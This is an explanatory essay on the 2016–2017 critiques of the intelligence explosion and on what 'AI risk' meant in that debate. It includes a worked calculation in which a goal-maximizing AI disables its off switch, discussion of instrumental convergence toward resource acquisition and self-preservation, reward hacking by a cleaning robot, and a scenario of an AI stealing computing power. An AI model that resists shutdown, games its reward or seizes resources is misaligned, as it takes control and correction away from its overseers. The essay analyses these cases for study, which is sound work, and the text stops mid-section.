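# Which Version of AI Risk the Intelligence Explosion Critics of 2016–2017 Were Attacking

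## Who criticised the intelligence explosion in 2016 and 2017, and who replied?

The intelligence explosion is the idea that a machine able to design better machines would set off a runaway rise in machine intelligence and leave people far behind. Between February 2016 and November 2017, six technologists published well-known attacks on that idea, or on the broader claim that AI far more capable than people could endanger humanity. Academics who took the danger seriously replied, as did the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies how to make highly capable AI systems safe. The two sides argued about computers, brains, the history of technology, and whether the critics were attacking claims their opponents actually made.

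### Four terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can, instead of one task such as playing Go or labelling photographs. There is no agreed test for it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017), in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, described AGI research as the attempt to build autonomous agents that operate much like beings in the world, and thought AI's recent successes were nothing like that. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski (2016), in the talk *Superintelligence*, complained that "general intelligence" can mean human-like reasoning, skill at designing AI, an understanding of human behaviour, proficiency with language or an ability to predict correctly, depending on the context.

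Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, defines a superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition leaves open whether the system is conscious, what goals it has and how people created it. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) summarises the possible routes Bostrom lists, which include simulated human brains running at high speed, genetic enhancement of people, and vast networks of humans and machines, though Bostrom thinks AI is the most plausible.

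The British mathematician I. J. Good named the intelligence explosion in 1965, in a passage that Toby Walsh (2016) quotes in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design even better machines. An explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Walsh's quotation ends before the condition in Good's sentence, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good's original account therefore included a worry about control as well as a claim about speed.

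Later writers use the term recursive self-improvement for Good's loop, in which a system repeatedly uses its abilities to improve those same abilities. They call the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence the takeoff, which is fast if it takes days to months and slow if it takes years or decades. According to Brundage, Bostrom did not rule out a slow takeoff but thought people should take the possibility of a fast or moderate one seriously.

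"Technological singularity" is the loosest of the four terms. Walsh traces it to the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who in 1958 recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technical progress leading to a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Ulam's recollection did not involve machine intelligence, but a 1993 prediction by Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction author, did. Vinge wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularised the term and puts the event around 2045. Walsh uses the term narrowly, for the point where a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially, quickly passing human intelligence by orders of magnitude. Brooks includes the comparison with a black hole,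 meaning that nobody has any idea what things will be like on the other side.

Walsh accepted one of these and rejected another. He expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but doubted the exponential runaway. In *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, a report for policy makers, the computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016) concluded that some of the "singularities" in circulation are implausible or incoherent. One of the report's headings is "Which singularity do you mean?"

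### Why the subject was public

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that the arrival of superintelligent machines would probably be catastrophic unless people took great care over how the machines were designed and who governed them. Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended the book, and Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research. Brundage reports that $1.5 million of this was to go towards a centre led by Bostrom.

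In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". According to Walsh, who quotes the interview, Hawking expected such an AI to "take off on its own" and redesign itself at an ever increasing rate. Hawking was describing Good's intelligence explosion, though he didn't call it that, so a critic who attacked runaway self-improvement in 2016 was answering a claim made by one of the most famous people in the debate. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) reported that the question he heard most often at his talks was whether AIs would become so much smarter than people that humans would go extinct.

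Others had doubted Bostrom before 2016. According to Brundage's review, the economist Robin Hanson saw no plausible way for one project to raise its intelligence vastly faster than the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace doubted Bostrom's account of what happens once an AI can do its own AI research, and Yoshua Bengio, a leading machine learning researcher, thought that growing complexity might stall AI research.

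### The critics and the replies

The first critic was Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales and the Australian research body Data61. He presented his paper in February 2016 at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), whose *AI Magazine* republished it in 2017. All six of his arguments concern the exponential runaway. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who had posted a paper on self-improving software a year before Walsh's, addressed the arguments one at a time in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017). He reached similar conclusions but gave more weight to the chance that a singularity would happen.

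In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that the experts did not regard superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. He cited a survey that asked senior researchers honoured as AAAI fellows when superintelligence would arrive. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 people (41%) responded. None expected superintelligence within ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose "never".

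Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who had answered the survey, replied on 2 November 2016 in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked about danger. Etzioni answered the same day. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work.

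Cegłowski gave his talk, subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People", on 29 October 2016 at Web Camp Zagreb, a conference for web developers. He set out six premises that he thought Bostrom's argument needed, then objected to both the reasoning and the culture around it. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), published on 13 January 2017, addressed his objections in 22 numbered points but also praised him for laying out Bostrom's full argument well, apart from some minor details. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) credits the reply to Matthew Graves, who had just joined as a staff writer, while a mirror copy has the byline Matthew Gray. Presumably they are the same person.

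Kelly's essay came out on 25 April 2017 in Backchannel, an online technology magazine. He named Hawking, Musk, Gates, the writer Sam Harris and the physicist Max Tegmark among the very smart people who believed that a takeover by AI was likely. He set five "heresies" against five assumptions he found in their scenario, the first being that intelligence does not lie on a single dimension. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, replied in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* on a university blog. He argued that superintelligence could exist even if all five heresies were true, because it only needs to outperform people.

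Brooks, a veteran roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, wrote his essay on 2 September 2017. He opened it by praising an opinion piece that Etzioni had published in the *New York Times* the day before. His seven "sins" are habits of thought that lead to bad forecasts. His target is easier to identify than most because, before listing the sins, he gave a separate verdict on each of four predictions: AGI, the Singularity, very capable machines with misaligned values, and machines that actively dislike humans.

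The last of the six was François Chollet, the creator of Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks. His site lists the essay as *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), dated 27 November 2017, but its original title was stronger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI and one of the earliest writers on AI risk, quoted it as "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published on 6 December. Yudkowsky set out only to judge whether Chollet's particular arguments were valid, not to make the whole case for an explosion. Three days later, the theoretical computer scientist Boaz Barak published a response, *On the Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), after finding Chollet's essay through an unenthusiastic blog post by his colleague Scott Aaronson.

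### Two complaints

Proponents complained that the critics were attacking the wrong argument. Dafoe and Russell wrote that Etzioni was "not even addressing the reason" for the influence of Bostrom's book, which in their view was its explanation of why superintelligent AI could have very bad consequences and why work on the problem should start long beforehand. They were worried about the misaligned-optimizer argument, that a capable system pursuing a goal that differs from what people want could cause a catastrophe even if it was neither conscious nor malevolent.

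People were already making this complaint, mostly about the press, before Walsh or Etzioni published their criticisms. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), on the World Economic Forum's site, explained that the worry was that human extinction would be a side effect, not that a machine would "wake up" and want to wipe people out. The following year, Brundage wrote that numerous op-eds had tried to debunk Gates and Musk by pointing to the limitations of current AI. He thought they missed Bostrom's point, since the safety problem could be hard enough to need work decades in advance. A complaint about newspaper columns may not apply to Walsh's paper or Chollet's essay, so each of the six texts needs to be checked separately.

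In 2017, sceptics complained that their opponents kept changing the argument, though rarely in quite those words. Brooks came close when he wrote that people he debated about AGI told him he did not understand how powerful it would be. He objected that nobody can refute a claim about a technology with no known limits, but that makes the claim untestable, not shifting. A reader commenting under Felten's post came closer. The reader suspected that people and machines have "intelligence" in two distinct senses, and wrote that those who proclaim the superiority of AI "need to alter the rules of the game".

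In his reply, Yudkowsky agreed that Chollet had described roughly what Yudkowsky meant in 1998 by a "seed AI", the first system in the self-improving loop, so on that point Chollet had the right target. But Yudkowsky also wrote that he would now ask a more general question about how a system's power grows with added resources and further optimization, in which self-improvement is only one factor.

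Both complaints could be right. If people used "AI risk" for several arguments, a critic who answered one would be told it was the wrong one, and could easily conclude that the argument had changed.

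## What did "AI risk" mean, and what is the misaligned-optimizer argument?

In the years before the critics published, people used "AI risk" and "the singularity" for at least five different claims. Some people believed several of them, but each has its own premises.

- (a) Accelerating change: technology as a whole improves exponentially, and machines will overtake people at a date that forecasters can roughly predict.
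- (b) A fast intelligence explosion: once machines can do the work of improving AI, they will pass from human level to superintelligence within days or months.
- (c) Hostile or conscious machines: AI systems will "wake up", or come to hate people, and attack.
- (d) The misaligned optimizer: a very capable system will cause a catastrophe while pursuing a goal that leaves out things people care about.
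- (e) Ordinary accidents: learning systems, including quite simple ones, will do unintended harm because people designed or trained them badly.

### Accelerating change and the intelligence explosion

Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of accelerating change, relies on extending trend lines. The usual examples, according to an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, are Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), internet speed, gene sequencing and the resolution of brain scans.

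Yudkowsky's essay *Three Major Singularity Schools* (MIRI, 2007) separated this idea from Good's more than eight years before Walsh presented his paper. Yudkowsky gave each school a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, so one can predict with fair precision when AI will arrive | Kurzweil |
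| Event Horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict that future, because it takes an equally smart mind to know what a superhuman one would do | Vinge |
| Intelligence Explosion | Intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence closes a loop | The loop runs away and produces superintelligence before it reaches physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

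The three schools' core claims support each other, but their strong claims conflict. A forecast that extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099 contradicts Vinge, who held that such a future is unpredictable. It also contradicts the strong version of the intelligence explosion, in which progress would by then be far ahead of the old curve. Yudkowsky found it "very annoying" when people mashed the three schools into "Singularity paste".

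Yudkowsky compared the strong version of the intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Small differences around that threshold have large effects. If each improvement leads to 0.9 others, the process dies out after a total of ten improvements, but if each leads to 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains more than a hundred.

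In Bostrom's account, as Brundage summarises it, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals "optimization power" (the effort going into improving it) divided by "recalcitrance" (how hard it is to improve). The important moment is the crossover, when the system starts to contribute more to its own improvement than its developers do. After that, effort grows with intelligence, so growth accelerates unless improvement becomes harder at least as quickly. Yudkowsky had already written at length about the returns on reinvesting intelligence in self-improvement in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he called the subject an open problem.

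Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* later divided the claim further, by what AI would have to automate. AI might need only to improve software, to improve chip technology as well, or to do both and also take over chip production. Forethought expects AI to automate software first and chip production last. Delays are also shortest for software, where they come from training new models, and longest for chip production, where they come from building new factories.

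Yudkowsky's three schools concern the speed of change and how far people can predict it, not whether AI will harm anyone. A rapid intelligence explosion could in principle go very well, and Bostrom thought the outcomes ranged from extremely good to human extinction. To show that superintelligence is dangerous, a proponent needs a further argument about what such a system would do.

### Hostile and conscious machines

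Films usually explain why a machine would harm people by making it conscious and resentful. But consciousness and danger are separate, since a conscious machine could be harmless and one with no experiences could kill people.

Critics had conflated the different claims before 2016. In Edge's 2014 conversation *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier treated "the singularity, or super-intelligence" as different names for one threshold, and compared belief in it to a superstitious idea of divinity. But he also complained that people used "AI" both for a set of algorithms, which he admired, and for a mythology about creating a new kind of creature, which he thought was "a stupid mess".

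Lanier imagined cheap, 3D-printed assassination drones and thought it made no difference whether terrorists, disaffected teenagers or an AI system sent them out. In his view, the danger lies in the drones, so society should control them. This is a good reply to someone who fears that an algorithm will turn murderous. It is less effective against the misaligned-optimizer argument, in which the software matters because it could find its own reasons to acquire equipment and to stop people from taking it away.

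Russell replied to Lanier and the other contributors on the same site. He agreed that many arguments about AI had been unconvincing, including ones that relied on consciousness and evil intent emerging spontaneously. But he complained that many of the contributors had answered those arguments and ignored the more substantial ones from Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro.

Two years earlier, Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, had warned against attributing human motives to machines. He borrowed Yudkowsky's example of old science fiction magazine covers showing bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists had assumed that an alien with a different evolutionary history would share human sexual tastes. Bostrom thought an AI could be stranger than any alien, because an alien would at least have evolved. An AI might have no interest in food, status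 or revenge, and its only fundamental goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

### The misaligned-optimizer argument

Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell each supplied parts of the argument, and none of them put it in exactly the following form. Assembled from their work between 2008 and 2014, it runs:

1. Capability. People will build systems that are much better than people at finding actions that achieve a goal, and those systems will be able to act in the world.
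2. Orthogonality. Skill at achieving goals does not bring any particular goal with it, so a very capable system could have almost any final goal.
3. Instrumental convergence. For most final goals, a capable system does better if it keeps running, keeps its goal unchanged and gains resources.
4. Difficulty of specifying goals. People do not know how to give a system a goal that captures everything they care about, and a system pursuing an incomplete goal has no reason to protect what the goal omits.
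5. Conclusion. Unless its designers take great care, a sufficiently capable system is therefore likely to do catastrophic harm, even if its goal looked harmless.

The argument doesn't depend on AI being conscious or malicious. It doesn't depend on AI improving quickly either, although proponents disagreed about whether the danger would be as great if AI improved slowly.

#### Capability and goals

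Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 presentation, describes an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. The system could be built from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. Bostrom used "intelligence" similarly, to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to an end.

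Omohundro's standard example was a chess-playing robot, which he said would resist being turned off, break into other machines and steal resources unless people designed it very carefully. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, objected that this is impossible by definition. A chess program searches through the positions and moves that its designers defined, and its goal means nothing outside them. With more computing power it would search those positions more deeply, but it would never start looking for ways to protect its power supply.

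The objection is correct about ordinary chess programs, which compare only chess moves and so cannot choose to guard a plug. But it doesn't apply to a system that can act in the physical world or on the internet and whose model of the world includes its own off switch. The argument therefore applies only to systems that are goal-directed in a fairly demanding sense: they must have a goal that concerns the world, and choose among many kinds of action by predicting their effects on that goal.

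#### Orthogonality

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. He allowed some exceptions. For instance, a very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

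Bostrom replied to the natural objection that a sufficiently intelligent being would work out what is right and then want to do it. He argued that a system could be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral facts, even if there are moral facts that move every fully rational agent. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be extremely good at getting what he wants, which is the only ability the thesis is about.

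Cegłowski doubted the thesis, but accepting it concedes little. Bostrom noted that it concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, not how easy it would be to give a superintelligence any particular goal. The thesis alone therefore rules out the assumption that a smart machine must be kind, but it doesn't establish how likely the machine is to be dangerous.

#### Instrumental convergence

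Omohundro's version of the next step, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), was a set of "basic AI drives", tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He argued that a system that can change its own software has good reason to improve itself, since a better algorithm helps with everything it does afterwards. Before altering itself, it has reason to work out exactly what its goals are, in case an alteration damages them. It also has reason to remove inconsistencies in its preferences, because those waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever and end up no better off.

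According to Omohundro, this process ends in a system that behaves like the rational agent of economics, which has a utility function (a numerical score for every outcome) and chooses the action with the highest expected score. Such a system will protect itself and its utility function, and acquire resources.

Bostrom reached similar conclusions with fewer steps. An agent whose goal lies in the future is more likely to achieve it if the agent still exists then, still has the same goal, and has better knowledge, technology and resources. This argument doesn't require the agent to rewrite its own code first, so doubting that machines will rewrite themselves is a better objection to Omohundro's derivation than to Bostrom's. Bostrom also doubted that agents have a strong general reason to remove every inconsistency, since an agent loses little by making mistakes if it never meets anyone able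 to exploit them.

Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most adults in modern societies have a reason to file a tax return, whatever else they want from life, but nobody would call this a drive. He preferred the term "convergent instrumental values", meaning intermediate aims that would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

Omohundro gave a shorter version of his argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). He wrote that if your goal is to play good chess, and you can't play chess once someone turns you off, then you should try to stop them. The same reasoning leads to copying yourself, acquiring resources and improving your algorithms. He thought it also applied to companies, committees and bacteria, and named one exception, the "perverse" goal of turning yourself off. He complained that audience members had stood up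 and shouted at him over an idea his nine-year-old nephew could follow.

This step conflicts with the strong form of Vinge's event horizon. If nobody can predict anything about a superhuman mind, then proponents can't predict that one would seek resources. Bostrom answered that we can predict a superintelligence's aims without being able to predict its methods. We might expect it to gather matter and energy, for example, without knowing how it would do so.

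Bostrom's largest claims concern resources. With mature technology, an agent could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including more computers and better defences. It could also send out self-replicating probes, so a single launch would eventually bring in resources from other stars. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet would then have a reason to expand beyond it. Bostrom allowed that an agent without such technology may not find it worthwhile to gather more, and that one facing rivals of similar power may have no opportunity to. The most alarming conclusions therefore depend on the agent being extremely capable and facing little opposition.

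#### Specifying the goal

The argument so far also applies to a machine whose goals match what people want. It would have reasons to stay on and gain resources, but it would use them to help. The danger comes from the difficulty of getting the goal right.

Russell explained the difficulty by noting that computer scientists normally take the utility function as given and try to maximize it. Answering a later question on Edge, he wrote that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions". A machine might decide to turn all the reachable matter in the universe into paperclips and invent incredible technologies along the way, but the decision would still be "just plain dumb".

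In his 2014 reply, Russell gave a more technical reason to expect bad results. A system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect will often push the others to extreme values, and if people care about one of those, the outcome may be very undesirable. For example, a factory manager told only to maximize output might drain waste into the river. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on AI alignment, questioned how general this is. Russell's claim is probably true if the goal is to maximize or minimize some quantity, but it is less obvious if the system only has to keep its variables at plausible values.

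Simple instructions in words have the same problem. Brundage repeats an example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, in which an AI told to keep people "safe and happy" might bury everyone in concrete coffins and keep them on heroin drips.

Proponents were less pessimistic about this step than their critics often supposed. Omohundro had seen no evidence that aligning goals with human values is extremely hard, though he found that simple proposals tend to recreate the original problem in a more complicated form. Russell thought that machines could learn about human values from the vast record of human behaviour and share what they learned with each other. He also saw solid economic incentives to do this, since nobody will want a domestic robot that doesn't understand what its owners value. MIRI was more worried. The likelihood of the conclusion depends heavily on who is right, and in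 2014 nobody had much evidence.

#### From premises to catastrophe

The final step also assumes that the means an AI finds useful would threaten people, which Bostrom's paper leaves implicit. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2012) reconstructed the paper as three theses, although Bostrom names only orthogonality and instrumental convergence. The blog described the worry as an AI stumbling upon "good tricks" of means-end reasoning that are not benign. If there are enough resources for everyone, a wide range of agents might find it useful to acquire them without any agent threatening people.

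Bostrom thought otherwise because human beings are made of useful matter and might interfere. He imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It will cooperate with people as long as that leads to more digits. If it ever expects more digits from destroying humanity, its behaviour will change at once, although its goal has not changed. He concluded that people shouldn't treat a system's good behaviour as proof of good goals if the system might one day become much more powerful.

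### The off switch

Proponents were not reassured by the obvious response that people could turn the machine off. Alan Turing mentioned that possibility in a 1951 radio address, imagining people keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". A small calculation illustrates the proponents' reasoning.

Suppose a system chooses whichever plan leads to the most paperclips on average. If it runs without interruption, it will make 100. There is a 50% chance that someone will switch it off before it makes any. It can also disable the switch, which takes time and materials that could have made five paperclips.

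- If it leaves the switch alone, it expects 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 paperclips.
- If it disables the switch, it expects 100 − 5 = 95.

The system will disable the switch even if it has no fear of death. This is a simple example of instrumental convergence, because the result is the same if we replace paperclips with stamps, digits of pi or vaccinated children, as long as the numbers stay the same.

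However, the conclusion depends on the numbers. Disabling the switch is worthwhile only if it uses fewer paperclips than the expected loss from a shutdown, which here is the probability of a shutdown multiplied by 100. If disabling the switch used five paperclips, the system would leave it alone when the probability was below 5%. It would also leave the switch alone if disabling it used more than 50.

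Now suppose the task is to make 10 paperclips, and all 10 already exist. The system has achieved its goal whether or not anyone turns it off, so it gains nothing by disabling the switch. If disabling the switch takes any time or resources, leaving it alone is better. This depends on the task being finished as well as limited. If none of the 10 had been made, the system would make 5 on average if it left the switch alone, and 10 if it disabled the switch and still had time to make them all, so it would again have an incentive to disable the switch.

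Bostrom pointed out a further complication in a footnote about an agent that has to make 32 paperclips. The agent can never be certain that it has succeeded, so it might use extra resources to check repeatedly. Suppose our system is 99% sure that it has made its 10 paperclips, and that staying on to check and repair them would raise this to 99.9%. If there is a 50% chance of a shutdown, disabling the switch improves its chance of success by 0.45 percentage points. This gives the system a reason to disable the switch, though one so weak that even a small downside would outweigh it.

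Limited tasks are therefore a promising way to make systems safer, as MIRI said in its reply to Cegłowski. But MIRI didn't expect developers to limit systems this way by default. Game theory, economics and AI all use mathematics that describes an agent maximizing something, and maximization is easier to specify than limited effort. Companies also have commercial reasons to prefer a system that does more.

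#### A machine that is unsure of its goal

The paperclip system treats a shutdown as bad luck, like a lightning strike. Russell and three colleagues at Berkeley asked what happens if a system treats the person's decision as information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a robot that tries to do what a human wants but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U. It can bypass the human and act at once, switch itself off (which has a value of zero), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human can allow the action or press the off switch.

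Suppose the robot estimates that U is equally likely to be +100 or −60. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, and the human knows the true value and chooses sensibly, the human will allow the action if U is +100 and block it if U is −60, so waiting has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. The robot does best by leaving the switch alone, because the human will press it only when acting would be a mistake.

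Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this for the general case. If the human is rational, the robot never has a reason to disable the switch, and if it thinks U could be either positive or negative, it has a definite reason not to. That reason weakens as the robot becomes more certain about what the human wants, and it can vanish if the human makes mistakes. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the passenger an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the analysis to people of limited rationality and concludes that a robot will then leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about their preferences.

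This result shows that instrumental convergence depends on how the agent is designed. A system that treats its goal as settled has a reason to resist correction, while one that treats its goal as a guess about what people want may not. Both proponents and critics could draw on this, since the danger Omohundro described is real for the kind of agent found in textbooks, but a different design might avoid it if engineers can build a system with the right sort of uncertainty and that uncertainty lasts.

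### Ordinary accidents

In June 2016, four months after Walsh presented his paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described a kind of AI risk that requires no superintelligence. Amodei, Olah and their colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley were concerned with accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. They wrote that much of the public discussion had been about extreme scenarios, such as superintelligent agents with badly specified objectives. They thought people could discuss accidents productively without these scenarios, which could lead to imprecise speculation.

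They illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: its reward depends on seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: it can't ask about every object, but it should treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper.
- Safe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
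- Distributional shift: habits it learned in an office turn out to be dangerous in a factory.

Side effects and reward hacking come from giving a system the wrong objective, so they are small cases of the specification problem that worried Russell. Amodei and colleagues also showed why the obvious fixes fail. If the designers penalise the robot for any change to the room, it will try to prevent everyone else from changing the room too. Comparing the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing is better, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box. A third idea is to penalise the robot for having influence, using a standard mathematical measure. By that measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as a single bit of influence, and the robot might smash a vase to lose the option of smashing it later.

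Researchers soon tested some of these problems on working software. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presents simple environments, including ones for side effects and for agents that exploit errors in their reward. The two learning algorithms tested became quite good at earning the reward they were given, but failed on the problems where that reward did not match what the designers wanted. The researchers expected this, since neither algorithm was built to handle such a mismatch.

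This kind of evidence supports one premise of the misaligned-optimizer argument, that it is easy to write down the wrong goal and hard to repair it, but gives much less support to the others. A cleaning robot that breaks a vase isn't planning to stop anyone from unplugging it, so a sceptic can accept every example in the paper and still doubt that machines will ever be capable enough to threaten humanity. Amodei and colleagues left that question open, though they expected accidents to matter more as systems became more autonomous and worked in more complicated environments.

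### What each claim requires

The table compares the five claims on the points the critics most often disputed. "Speed" means rapid progress, and "single scale" means that every mind can be ranked by one quantity of intelligence. An intelligence explosion would not require machines to have goals of their own, because people could direct each round of improvement. The loop requires only that skill at designing AI can keep growing, not that all intelligence fits on a single scale.

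| Claim | Speed | Consciousness | Hostility | Single scale | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Accelerating change | Yes, as a steady exponential trend | No | No | No, but it needs measurable trends | No |
| (b) Fast intelligence explosion | Yes, within days or months | No | No | No, but skill at designing AI must keep growing | No, if people direct each round |
| (c) Hostile or conscious machines | No | In the "waking up" version | In the "hatred" version | No | Yes |
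| (d) Misaligned optimizer | No, though speed leaves less time to correct mistakes | No | No | No, but it needs great skill at planning and acting | Yes |
| (e) Ordinary accidents | No | No | No | No | No, a badly chosen objective or poor training data is enough |

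## Were the critics attacking a fast, self-improving singularity?

Walsh and Chollet attacked a fast, self-improving singularity, and both described it clearly. Kelly attacked it in part of his essay, Brooks treated it as one prediction out of four, and Cegłowski took on Bostrom's argument as a whole. Etzioni instead asked AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive, and people who agree on a date can still disagree about how quickly a machine would improve itself.

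Proponents did claim that a machine could rapidly improve itself. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) imagined a machine that makes itself vastly more intelligent by rewriting its own software, or by buying or stealing computing power. By the time these gains ran out, it would be smart enough to work out how proteins fold. It would then email DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and use the resulting proteins to build molecular factories and faster processors.

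Yudkowsky offered the intelligence explosion as one of three scenarios. Another was the "intelligence fizzle". He argued, as the critics would four years later, that for most interesting tasks a steady gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power, so a machine that reinvests its gains gets very little back. Suppose a system puts 1,000 units of work into improving itself, and the return is the natural logarithm of the work. It gains 6.908 units. If it reinvests those, its return rises only to 6.915. The third scenario, "combustion", falls between the fizzle and the explosion, with AI gradually speeding up an economy that is already growing exponentially.

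### A simple model of the loop

In Bostrom's account, the rate of improvement equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. To get a growth curve from this, suppose that a system does all the work of improving itself, so that optimization power rises in step with its intelligence, I. Suppose also that recalcitrance changes in a regular way as I grows. Then

dI/dt = 0.1 · I^k

The left side is the rate at which intelligence grows. The exponent k measures how much each gain helps with the next one, after allowing for any extra difficulty. Nobody in the debate proposed this equation, its units are arbitrary, and it treats intelligence as a single number, which some critics rejected. It is only an illustration, but it distinguishes positions that the word "explosion" conflates. The table starts with I = 1.

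| k | Recalcitrance as I grows | I at t = 5 | I at t = 10 | Time to reach I = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rises in proportion to I | 1.5 | 2 | 90 |
| 0.5 | Rises with the square root of I | 1.56 | 2.25 | 43 |
| 1 | Stays the same | 1.65 | 2.72 | 23 |
| 2 | Halves each time I doubles | 2 | Infinite | 9 |

The first three rows have similar values at t = 10, but by t = 100 they reach 11, 36 and about 22,000. When k is 2, the first doubling takes 5 units of time, the next 2.5 and the next 1.25, so intelligence becomes infinite at t = 10.

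Only this last case is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Its curve has the same shape as 1/(1 − t). Walsh used that function to point out that many proponents predict only exponential growth, which never becomes infinite. Exponential growth can also be slow. A January 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, compares it to a savings account that pays 1% interest and never makes its owner suddenly rich. Speed depends on the constant as well as on k. If k stays at 1 but the constant rises from 0.1 to 10, the system doubles about every 0.07 units of time instead of every 7.

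Walsh added that the answer depends on how we measure intelligence. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The Princeton post illustrates this, though its purpose was to cast doubt on an intelligence explosion. The Elo ratings of chess programs rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. The post argues that if designing machines is like playing chess, machine intelligence would grow barely faster than linearly.

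But a player who is 100 Elo points ahead should win 64% of the time, which is odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same amount. The programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent therefore grew exponentially. An explosion depends on how much a gain on either scale helps to design the next machine, which chess ratings don't measure.

### Chollet's bottlenecks

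Chollet had doubted an intelligence explosion for years before his 2017 essay. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), he argued that science progresses roughly linearly even though society gives it exponentially growing resources. For example, he thought physics had advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the fifty years before, and perhaps slightly less.

He explained this with a simulation of 100 possible discoveries, each given a random impact and a random amount of required effort, both from 0 to 100. Researchers arrived one at a time, each with 100 points of effort, and made the most valuable set of remaining discoveries they could with that effort. On average over 100 runs, the first researcher's discoveries had a total impact of 801, the second's 310 and the third's 246.

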